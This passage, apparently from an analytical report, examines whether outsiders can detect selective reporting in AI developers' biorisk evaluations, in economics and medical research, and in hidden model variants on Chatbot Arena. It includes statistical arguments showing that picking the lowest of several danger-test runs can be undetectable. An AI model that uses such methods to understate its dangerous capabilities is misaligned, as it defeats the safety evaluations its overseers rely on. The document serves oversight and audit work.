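Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the danger. All participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors in their plans.

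The upper threshold was impossible to reach because the internet-only group scored 25%, so a ratio of 5 would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative version, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required 105%. Only the lower threshold could therefore affect the decision, and Opus 4 narrowly missed it. If the internet-only group had scored 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

The text accompanying the results doesn't define the ± figures, and the conclusion depends on what they mean. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had nine people and that the figures are standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores varied. The standard error of the internet-only average is then 13/√9, or 4.3 points. Combining the relative errors of the two averages gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4's ratio and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4's. On this reading, the trial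 supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently. If the ± figures are instead 95% margins of error for the averages, the intervals widen to 1.4 to 4.4 and 0.9 to 3.0, and the trial alone can't show that either model was under the threshold.

Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including a review by Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who found it clearly less capable than Opus 4. But the participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably weaker than the final version.

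It is also unclear how a written plan translates into laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which access to Claude gave no detectable advantage, though the people without it also did surprisingly well. The trial had eight participants, so it could have missed even a large effect.

### Looking for results just under a threshold

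Researchers in economics and medicine look for selective reporting by checking whether published results cluster on the favorable side of a threshold. An outsider could try the same with tests for dangerous capabilities. If developers sometimes stop prompting, choose a scoring rule or drop a run to stay under a threshold, too many results will fall just below it.

Suppose an outsider has eight results close to their thresholds, and that honest results fall below the threshold half the time and biased ones 70% of the time. The outsider flags the set if at least seven of the eight are below.

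- **False-positive rate:** eight honest results can fall in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns, and nine of those have at least seven results below. The rate is 9/256, or 3.5%.
- **Power:** the probability of at least seven below when the bias is present is 8 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3 + 0.7⁸, or about 26%.

The test would therefore miss this fairly strong bias about three times out of four. Flagging a set when six or more results are below would catch more bias, but it would also flag 14% of honest sets. To reach 80% power at a false-positive rate of about 5%, the outsider would need about 37 results and would flag the set if 24 or more were below.

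The three reports fall far short of that number. Their biology and chemistry sections describe about 18 tests, counting each benchmark once, and only four have a numerical threshold stated in the text. All four are Anthropic's: the human trial, the long-form virology tasks, SecureBio's virology test and the 33 bioweapons questions. A set of general laboratory benchmarks is arguably a fifth, because Anthropic required the model to match human scores on all four parts. For its other tests, Anthropic relied on expert judgment, verbal criteria or bounds without stated values, and it withheld some thresholds as too sensitive to publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave no numerical thresholds for any of their biology tests.

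Few of the results with a threshold landed near it. Opus 4's human trial produced a result of 2.53, just under the threshold of 2.8, and one virology task produced 0.83, just over the threshold of 0.80. With four results or fewer, the clustering test couldn't flag anything at a 5% false-positive rate, because even with honest reporting, four results would all fall below their thresholds 6% of the time.

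Even with more data, honest results may fall below a threshold more often than above it, because models improve with each release and developers tend to retire a test once models pass it. If 60% of honest results fell below the threshold instead of 50%, the eight-result test would flag honest developers 11% of the time. The test also doesn't account for what a developer did with its result. The human trial would count toward suspicion because it fell just short of the threshold, yet Anthropic responded by adding safeguards.

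### Criticism that accepts the numbers

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman accepted the published scores and asked whether the companies' conclusions followed from them. Stein-Perlman mainly objected that the companies rarely explained why results that often looked strong meant that a model was safe.

OpenAI is the clearest case. It reported four biology tests for o3 and described the first as close to saturation. Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the experts on the other three, which slightly overstates the results. On the open-ended laboratory questions, all the OpenAI models fell short of the experts' consensus, and only a version of o3 with web browsing and no safety training beat the median expert. Stein-Perlman's central point still holds, because OpenAI never explained how it concluded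 from these scores that o3 was "on the cusp", or which scores would have put it over the threshold.

Stein-Perlman made similar complaints about the other two reports. Google DeepMind's stated reason was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", but it published only multiple-choice test scores, with no human comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Stein-Perlman also called Anthropic's thresholds for the human trial and the 33 bioweapons questions "absurd". The trial's upper threshold was impossible to reach, which supports that description. The threshold for the questions required the model to match or beat experts on more than 80% of them, which a typical expert could not expect to do against other experts.

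A second complaint was that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were. On part of a test of AI research skill, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR measured 0.51 for the same model. Other researchers re-ran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's result on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it changed its scoring to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that these examples were cherry-picked, so they can't show how common the problem is, only that its effect on scores can be far larger than the sampling error in any of these tests.

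The companies' documents contain partial answers. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. It also shares its complete assessment, including the sensitive thresholds, with outside testing partners, so people outside the company have seen more of its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that its scores were a lower bound on what its models could do and predicted that they would soon cross the High threshold. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the Opus 4 safeguards as "precautionary and provisional". That explains why Anthropic acted without proof of danger, but in none of these answers did either company specify which results would have changed a reassuring conclusion.

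A commenter on the forum copy of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests are poor guides to what a model can do in practice. That is a fair reason to set a threshold high, but it also makes a score below the threshold less reassuring. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much, though Opus 4 appears to be at least one exception.

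This kind of criticism needs no statistical power, because it doesn't try to distinguish bias from chance. Even if every score in OpenAI's report were exactly right and free of noise, the report would still lack an argument connecting the scores to the conclusion. A reader could see that from the report alone, without a second measurement or a known true value. Because the criticism examines only what the report says, it can't catch a developer that invents its scores or hides bad runs behind a well-argued report. A missing argument also doesn't mean that the conclusion is false, since the company may have good reasons that it left out.

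### Reports since then

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Developers have also acknowledged more risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated GPT-5, a successor to o3, as High in biology and chemistry, and it lists a broader set of biology tests for GPT-5 than o3 had. In 2026 Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it now has an incentive to report low scores mainly for CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

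The conclusions about that higher threshold depend heavily on judgment. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 later passed two of Anthropic's numerical marks, but the conclusion did not change, so passing those marks is not the kind of falsifying result that Reed and colleagues were looking for.

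Other developers also define their thresholds largely in words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* is a separate document about the company's safety framework. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such document, but the new report still describes the framework's thresholds in words, as capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

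Refusals can also make newer models hard for outside testers to score. In 2026 SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests, yet had the highest scores of any model on the questions they answered. Leaving refusals out of the score avoids underrating such models, but it could overrate them if the questions they refused were harder.

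## Tests for selective reporting in economics and medicine

Economists and medical researchers publish far more results than AI developers do, so outsiders have much more data to check. Both fields have a long-standing problem with selective reporting. Journals may reject studies that find no effect, which is called publication bias. Researchers may try several analyses and report the one that looks best, which is called p-hacking because it usually means searching for a low p-value. Statisticians have designed many forensic tests for both practices. They measure the power of these tests by simulating many studies, some deliberately biased, and counting how often each test detects the bias.

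### Small trials and large trials

*Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues, 1997) presents a standard test for meta-analyses, reviews that combine several studies of the same question, such as trials of one drug. Small trials have larger chance errors than big ones. If disappointing results go unpublished, a small trial has to overstate the effect by more than a big one to get published, so the small trials in the review will show larger effects.

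The test plots each trial's estimated effect against its standard error and fits a straight line, giving more weight to the more precise trials. If nobody has hidden any results and the drug works equally well everywhere, the line should be flat apart from chance. Suppose instead that a drug does nothing and journals publish only results more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Published trials with a standard error of 0.4 will then show an average effect of 0.94, while those with a standard error of 0.1 will show 0.23, so the line will have a steep slope, which the test detects.

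Egger and colleagues tried the test on eight meta-analyses, each of which they could compare with a large trial. Four showed a bigger effect than the trial, and the test flagged three of them. It flagged none of the four that agreed with the trial. These results are encouraging, but eight comparisons are too few to measure how often the test works.

*Publication and related bias in meta-analysis* (Sterne, Gavaghan and Egger, 2000) measured the test's power by simulation. It based the simulated reviews on 78 published ones and counted a review as flagged when the test's p-value was below 0.1, a threshold that should flag about 10% of unbiased reviews. The table shows the share of biased reviews that the test flagged when the treatment had no effect.

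| Trials in the review | Moderate bias flagged, % | Severe bias flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.7 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 56.1 |
| 20 | 40.1 | 88.3 |
| 30 | 51.6 | 95.9 |

Egger's test works well for severe bias in large reviews, but for moderate bias in a review of five trials, it is barely better than flagging reviews at random. A test based on rank correlations did worse throughout, detecting severe bias in only 65.4% of reviews with 30 trials. *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* simulated other patterns of bias, allowed only 5% false positives, and found Egger's test weaker. Even 50% power required extreme bias or a large number of studies, such as more than 50.

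When Sterne and colleagues applied the test to the 78 real reviews, it flagged 21. About eight would be expected if none were biased, so some of the reviews probably were. But 21 is a poor estimate of how many. If every review had contained ten trials and moderate bias, the test would have flagged only about 18. A slope can also have causes other than selective reporting, since small trials tend to be less rigorous and may study different kinds of patients. The test also flagged too many unbiased reviews in some situations, such as when all the trials were of similar size.

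### When the studies differ from one another

Most of these tests work best when every study measures the same true effect. *How to Detect Publication Bias in Psychological Research* compared six of them in 2,640 simulated situations and found that all performed poorly when the true effects varied.

One of the six, the test of insufficient variance, shows why. If researchers divide each study's result by its standard error, chance alone gives these ratios a variance of about 1. Hiding the non-significant results makes the remaining ratios too similar, which pushes the variance below 1. When the true effect was zero in every study and all non-significant results were hidden, this test caught the bias more than 70% of the time with only five studies. But moderate differences between the true effects raised the variance to about 2.6 before any results were hidden. Hiding results from such a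 varied set usually leaves the variance above 1, so the test misses the bias. With ten studies that varied this much, none of the six tests reached 40% power, even though every non-significant result was missing.

The same variation in true effects made the bias larger, because studies with unusually large true effects were more likely to be published. It also caused false alarms in a test that compares the number of significant results with the number expected if all studies shared one true effect. When the average effect was small, the test flagged far too many sets of studies that had no selective reporting, even sets of only ten.

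Another problem with Egger's test is that it needs studies of different sizes. In simulations with no true effect, its average power was about 20% when studies had 20 to 30 participants per group, and about 60% when they had 10 to 40. In its training slides, Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, advises using such tests only with at least ten studies, and never when all the studies are similar in size. It also warns that the tests usually can't rule out publication bias.

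An outsider who pooled AI danger tests would have a much more varied set than ten trials of one drug, because a virology quiz, a hacking challenge and a human trial measure different things, and the models tested differ in ability.

### Bias with an honest explanation

Better tests could solve some of these problems, but Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves that no test of the published statistics can solve all of them. The proof starts from a simple model of an honest result:

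**T = H + Z**

- T is the reported t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error.
- H is the true effect, also measured in standard errors. It varies from study to study, and outsiders don't know how.
- Z is the chance error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The distribution of honest results is the distribution of true effects with a known amount of noise added. Biased results have an honest explanation if adding the same noise to some other set of true effects would produce exactly the same distribution. An outsider then can't distinguish the biased studies from honest studies of different effects, however many results there are. Any valid test will flag the biased studies no more often than it flags honest ones.

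Suppose that errors in two fields follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first field, true effects follow the same distribution, and each researcher runs two analyses with independent errors and reports the larger result. Each reported result is the sum of a normal variable (the true effect) and the larger of two normal variables (the selected error). In the second field, researchers report honestly, but the true effects happen to be distributed like the larger of two such variables. Each result is again the sum of the same two parts, with the roles of error and true effect swapped. The two fields produce identical distributions of results, although selection has raised the average result in the first by 0.56 standard errors.

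Faridani extends this to researchers who report the best of any number of results. The selection is undetectable if

**s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)**

- k is the number of results the researcher chooses from.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between their chance errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and close to 1 if the analyses nearly always err together.
- s² is the variance of a normally distributed part of the true effects. The rest of their variation can take any form.

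For example, suppose each researcher reports the best of five results whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so the selection is undetectable if s is at least 0.63 standard errors. On average, the reported results are 0.82 standard errors too high.

The proof splits the best result's error into two independent parts: the average error of all five results, and the amount by which the best result's error exceeds that average. The average error is normal with variance 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. An honestly reported result has normal noise with variance 1, and the normal part of the true effects can supply the missing 0.4. The second part of the error then looks like a real effect.

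The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants low scores. On a 100-question danger test with a standard error of 5 points, reporting the lowest of five runs would understate the result by about 4 points on average. Outsiders who collected many such results and measured how far each was from its threshold could not detect the selection if the true distances had a normally distributed component with a standard deviation of at least 3.2 points. Real distances probably vary by much more than that, because models and tests differ so much, but they may not vary in the way the proof requires.

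More attempts don't necessarily make the selection detectable. The right-hand side of the condition never exceeds 1, so if s is at least one standard error, researchers could report the best of 100 independent results undetected. The reported results would be 2.5 standard errors too high on average.

Other forms of selection are undetectable whatever the true effects are. For example, a researcher can report an honest estimate but choose the smallest of several standard errors. If every true effect were zero and everyone halved the standard error in this way, about 33% of results would look significant instead of 5%. Under Faridani's assumptions, the results of two-sided tests would exactly match honest results from a field with many real effects.

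Journal editors can cause the same problem. In another of Faridani's examples, the true effects again follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and editors publish each result with a probability equal to the chance that its true effect is positive. The published results look exactly as if every true effect were positive, but a third of them come from studies whose true effect is negative. So the published results alone can't put an upper limit on how much selection has exaggerated a field's findings.

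### Retrying after a miss

If researchers try again only when their first result misses a cutoff, this selection is always detectable with enough data. Suppose a researcher reports a first result immediately if it is above a cutoff of 1.96, but otherwise runs a second analysis and reports the larger of the two results. The researcher always reports a first result just above the cutoff, but reports one just below it only if the second result is even lower. This creates a jump in the distribution of reported results at the cutoff. Honest results can't have such a jump because noise smooths their distribution.

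The amount of data an outsider needs can vary a thousandfold with the size of the true effects, as another invented example shows. Suppose that everyone retries in this way, that the two errors are independent, and that the outsider counts results in a narrow band on either side of the cutoff. If the true effects lie exactly at the cutoff, results just above it will be 50% more common than results just below, and the outsider will need about 190 results in the band for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true effects are zero, results just above the cutoff will be only 1.3% more common, and the outsider will need about 190,000.

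A test can therefore miss bias either because it has too few results or because results of that kind cannot reveal the bias. More results would eventually expose researchers who retry after a miss, even when the jump is tiny. But detecting researchers who report the best of five under Faridani's condition would require other information, such as a re-run of the analysis or a record of what the researchers had planned, which trial registration can provide.

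*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) modelled researchers who search across control variables, data sets and other choices. It compared those who stop once a result passes a cutoff with those who always report the lowest p-value. Stopping at a cutoff was easier to detect because it created jumps in the distribution of p-values. The hump just below p = 0.05 that many tests look for appeared only in special cases. Always reporting the lowest p-value shifted the whole distribution smoothly toward lower values. Only tests that check for more low p-values than honest research could produce had any power to detect this.

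The tests' power also depended strongly on the true effects, which outsiders don't know. Publication bias often made the tests more likely to flag selective reporting, but outsiders then couldn't tell from a flag whether researchers or journals had selected the results.

AI developers could plausibly select results in both ways. If a team re-runs a danger test only when the score crosses a threshold, the number of reported scores would jump at that threshold. A team that always reports its most reassuring run would be selecting more often, but might leave no detectable sign in the scores.

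### When only some reports are biased

Detection becomes much harder when only some researchers select their results, rather than all of them as in the examples so far. Faridani proves that when the share of biased results is of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results, no valid test has more power than its false-positive rate. A test that flags 5% of honest sets of results would flag only about 5% of sets with that share of biased results. The proof assumes that the true effects cover a continuous range and that the results are independent.

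Random variation in a set of n results is of the order of 1/√n, so biasing a share of that size changes the distribution by about as much as chance does. An ordinary test would still have some power to detect such a change. But here the true effects are unknown, and a slight shift in them can produce nearly the same change. The remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

With 36 AI model reports, 1/√n is one in six, or six biased reports. With 10,000 results, it is one in 100. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows and doesn't give an exact limit for small samples. But the theorem does mean that low power against mild selection isn't due to a poor choice of test. The earlier calculation with eight results near their thresholds had some power only because it assumed that outsiders knew how often honest results fall below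 a threshold.

A few dozen reports could still reveal bias if it were severe and of a kind the tests can detect. But if outsiders test them and find nothing, they have learned very little about whether some developers reported selectively.

### Economics articles and medical trials

No test can catch all selective reporting, but Faridani's projection test will catch any detectable selection if it has enough data. It finds the set of true effects that, with honest reporting, would produce results closest to the published ones. It flags the published results if the remaining distance is too large to be due to chance.

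Faridani applied a test for selective reporting to 19,155 statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals. The articles used four research methods, including randomized trials, and the test detected distortions for all four, with p-values of 0.04 or less.

Seven older tests gave much less clear results. Researchers round their estimates and standard errors, which makes the ratio of the two equal exactly 2 too often, and 2 is just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. Before correction for rounding, one older test found evidence of selective reporting in the randomized trials, with a p-value of 0.01. After analysts added random noise to undo the rounding, its p-value was 0.89, and none of the seven tests found evidence of selective reporting in any group. Faridani calculated the largest distortion that rounding could cause in the projection test, and the observed distances exceeded it.

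The finding still depends partly on Faridani's choice to center the test on 1.96, where selection is most likely. Without that adjustment, two of the four groups no longer showed a significant distortion. The adjustment is sensible, but a skeptic could fairly ask for the result to be confirmed on other articles. The test also can't identify which articles are affected or how exaggerated their results are, and many badly calculated t-statistics could produce the same result without any selection.

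Faridani then tested 17,680 results from 5,310 medical trials with at least 100 participants each, collected from Cochrane's reviews. The projection test found no distortion (p = 0.99), and neither did the older tests. This may be because Cochrane's reviewers look for unpublished results. A shortage of studies is unlikely to explain the lack of a finding, since the medical data contain many more independent studies than the economics data. There could still be selection of a kind that these tests cannot detect.

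Faridani also used the medical trials to measure power realistically, repeatedly drawing 1,500 trials that had measured several outcomes and keeping only the most significant outcome from each. The projection test detected this selection 71–78% of the time, depending on how the analysis handled rounding. None of the seven older tests detected it more than 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. When trials instead switched outcomes only after missing the cutoff, the projection test detected it 99% of the time, and the best older test detected it 14% of the time.

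Even the strongest of these tests missed more than a fifth of cases in which all 1,500 trials were biased. It would also be hard to apply to AI danger tests, because it assumes that chance errors are almost exactly normally distributed. A test with 13 questions has only 14 possible scores, so its errors come in large steps. Faridani recommends dropping any statistic that is rounded to steps larger than half a standard error. For a model that got half the questions right, applying this rule to test scores would exclude any test with fewer than 16 questions.

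### A cutoff test with three observations

A large set of results can also contain very few that a test can use. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 estimates from 42 studies of how much schoolchildren fell behind during the pandemic. One of its checks was a caliper test, which counts the results just above and just below a significance cutoff. The cutoff was −1.96 because learning losses are negative numbers.

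At the standard width of 0.10, only three of the 291 estimates were close enough to the significance threshold to count, two on the non-significant side and one on the significant side. Three estimates are too few for such a test to detect anything, as are the four AI results with stated thresholds. Widening the band to 0.50 raised the total to only 18. Two intermediate widths, with 16 estimates each, gave weak evidence of selection, but it disappeared at the widest setting.

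The studies were too large for a caliper test. Their median sample was 50,000 students, and half of the estimates were at least 11 standard errors from zero. Researchers with such clear results have no need to push them over the cutoff for statistical significance. They could still exaggerate the size of the loss, which the test would not detect.

Luskova and colleagues therefore used other methods, which estimate what the average would be without selective reporting. The uncorrected average was a loss of 0.14 standard deviations. Their two preferred methods both gave a loss of about 0.12, or roughly 30% of a school year, but other methods gave losses from 0.04 to 0.27. Discarding every significant loss, a deliberately extreme check, turned the average into a slight gain. Luskova and colleagues have good reasons for their preferences, since some of the other methods are unreliable for this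 kind of data, but a reader who distrusted those reasons could choose a very different estimate.

Caliper tests can also raise false alarms. Elliott and colleagues point out that true effects can create a hump in the distribution of test statistics near a cutoff even when all researchers report honestly.

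## Hidden model variants on public leaderboards

Outsiders who suspect selective reporting usually see only the published results, but on the AI leaderboard Chatbot Arena they could also count some of the unpublished attempts. The site, launched in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings with a statistical model similar to the Elo system in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

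LMArena (now called Arena), which runs the leaderboard, also lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. It gives the results to the developer privately and publishes a score only if the developer releases the model. A developer can therefore test many variants and release the one with the highest score.

### Counting Meta's variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. In November 2024 they complained to LMArena that one of these models seemed to get too few votes, and in the discussions that followed they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

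The researchers had records of about two million contests, but LMArena had removed the private tests from the data it released. So they wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. In 5,864 contests, they found 27 codenamed models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

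A model's statement about who made it isn't fully reliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. For seven of Meta's 27 variants, the evidence is four or fewer answers each. The other 20 each named Meta or Llama at least eight times, so the total is unlikely to be a large overestimate. LMArena disputed many of the paper's claims in its published reply, but not this count.

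Singh and colleagues never saw the variants' scores, so they couldn't show that Meta published the best one or tell how much Meta had gained.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that first appeared on LMArena's leaderboard was not the one Meta released for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version. *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put it in 32nd place.

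### The best of several equal variants

Picking the highest score produces a gain even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests k such variants, whose scores differ only by chance, and publishes the highest. On average, the published score will be too high by

**m × √(1 − ρ) × standard error**

- m is the average value of the highest of k independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
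- ρ is the correlation between the variants' chance errors.

If two variants have independent errors, their scores differ by 1.13 standard errors on average. The higher score is half that distance above their midpoint, so m is 0.56.

| Variants tested | Gain if ρ = 0, in standard errors | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
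| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The factor √(1 − ρ) appears because the variants share part of their error. This shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance and shifts every score equally, so the developer can't exploit it by choosing among variants. Only the rest of the error differs between variants, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the total error.

How correlated the errors in variants' scores are depends on the kind of test. Chatbot Arena gives each variant different requests and different voters, so even identical copies have nearly independent errors. On a fixed set of questions, variants of one model tend to fail on the same ones, so a developer who reports only the best score benefits less from luck.

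The same arithmetic applies in reverse to danger scores, where the lowest of ten independent results would be 1.54 standard errors too low on average. Suppose a model's true score is one standard error above the threshold. A single test would put it below the threshold 16% of the time. The lowest of ten would fall below it 82% of the time if the errors were independent, and 54% of the time if their correlation was 0.5.

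### How much the variants could have gained

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their paper gives two estimates. Its summary of findings reports about 100 rating points from ten variants, while the main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20. The higher estimate may come from an earlier version, since LMArena's technical critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, addresses a simulation with a 100-point gain.

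Both figures are much larger than luck alone would produce. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 13 points by luck. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 52% of contests instead of 50%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain from 50 tests at about 11 points. Singh and colleagues calculate just under 18 points for 50 identical variants, but their approximation runs high. The exact formula gives 14, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds.

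They disagree mainly about variants whose true ratings differ. In one of the paper's examples, those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. By the exact formula, the best of 50 variants would then score about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and about 4 would be luck. LMArena argues that there is nothing wrong with the 43 points, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

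That is a good answer if the developer releases the variant it tested and if voters' preferences are a fair measure of quality. Singh and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second condition. They trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On a test built from Arena requests, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mix to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that a language model had judged the answers and that the test's 500 fixed questions don't represent the live leaderboard. This limits what the experiment shows about Arena ratings, but the result still suggests that developers can tune a model to this kind of request without making it better in general.

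The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the scores' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. Chance can easily explain a 17-point gap, but a developer that can choose which score to publish still benefits from it. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Two pairs are too few to measure the average gain, and the researchers describe the second pair of scores as extreme ends of the results.

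LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. In its first response, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this missed the main point, since a developer could still choose the highest-scoring of dozens of variants and leave the other scores unpublished.

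### What the leaderboard changed

In a policy dated 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena introduced a "preliminary" label in September for every model that a developer had tested anonymously before release.

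Fresh votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not any advantage that comes from tuning a model to please voters. If the early votes still count, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 early ones removes about 40% of the gain from luck.

LMArena also addressed the kind of substitution seen with Maverick. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score published before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

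Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by publishing every private score permanently and capping the number of variants, for example at three per developer at a time. The latest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants and gives their results only to the developer. A reader of the leaderboard can see that a score is preliminary, but not how many variants the developer tried.

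### How many hidden tries a lead could survive

An outsider who doesn't know k can't use the best-of-k formula to correct a score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead ask how large k could be before a published lead stopped being convincing. They borrow the idea from a 1979 method for estimating how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn a published finding.

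They start with one model's lead over a fixed rival and divide it by its standard error to get z. They then assume the worst case in which the developer has no real advantage: every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The probability that the best of k variants would lead by at least z through luck is

**p = average over H of 1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))ᵏ**

- H is the luck that all the variants' leads share. It follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
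- r is the correlation between those leads. It depends on how similar the variants' errors are to each other and to the rival's.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the same distribution as H is below x.

For a given H, the expression raised to the power k is the probability that all k leads stay below z. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one reaches z. The lead remains statistically significant after accounting for k tries if p is at most 5%. Since outsiders don't know how similar the variants are, Yang and Chen repeat the calculation for a range of assumed similarities and plot the results as a curve.

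They applied the method to the top model on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Its lead had a z of 2.61, which would be convincing if the developer had tested only one model. The table shows the largest number of variants the developer could have tested with the lead still convincing. The last column also allows for uncertainty in the lead's standard error and in the model's similarity to its rival.

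| Assumed minimum similarity between variants | Variants survived, basic calculation | Variants survived, stricter calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

For example, if every pair of variants has a similarity of at least 0.56, the lead is convincing as long as the developer tried no more than 17 variants, or 8 on the stricter calculation. If the developer tried 27, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, the lead would be convincing only if the similarity was at least 0.69, or 0.85 on the stricter calculation. The curve does not show how many variants this developer tried.

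It is difficult to choose a plausible similarity between model variants because the estimate depends on how it is measured, and a skeptic and a defender of the same lead could each find a measurement that supports their view. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on two benchmarks. The typical correlation between two versions was 0.89 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. About 91% of the chance variation in that average came from the smaller benchmark, which had 1,319 mathematics questions, and the versions differed more on that benchmark. When the researchers treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark as the random units, instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

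The method also assumes that the developer chose all its variants before seeing any scores. It doesn't cover developers using each score to design the next variant, which is probably common.

Hidden tries mattered for very few of the leads on this leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads of one model over the next-ranked model from another developer, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden tries. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. This doesn't mean that the leaderboard can't separate strong models from weak ones, because neighbors in a list of almost 400 models are bound to be close. On Chatbot Arena, the experimental Llama 4 model ranked in the top ten in Yang and Chen's own analysis, but its lead of about one standard error was also too small to be convincing.

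An outsider could likewise ask how many hidden runs a developer could have picked from before a reassuring danger score stopped being convincing. If the runs' errors are independent, the limit is two runs for a score two standard errors below the threshold and 37 for a score three standard errors below. Claude Opus 4's score on the bioweapons questions was far enough below Anthropic's threshold to put the limit at about 700. The true limit is lower because the human grading was so variable, but picking a lucky run is still an unlikely explanation for the score. Weak prompting remains a possible explanation because it would lower the score on every run.

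### Who keeps the unpublished results

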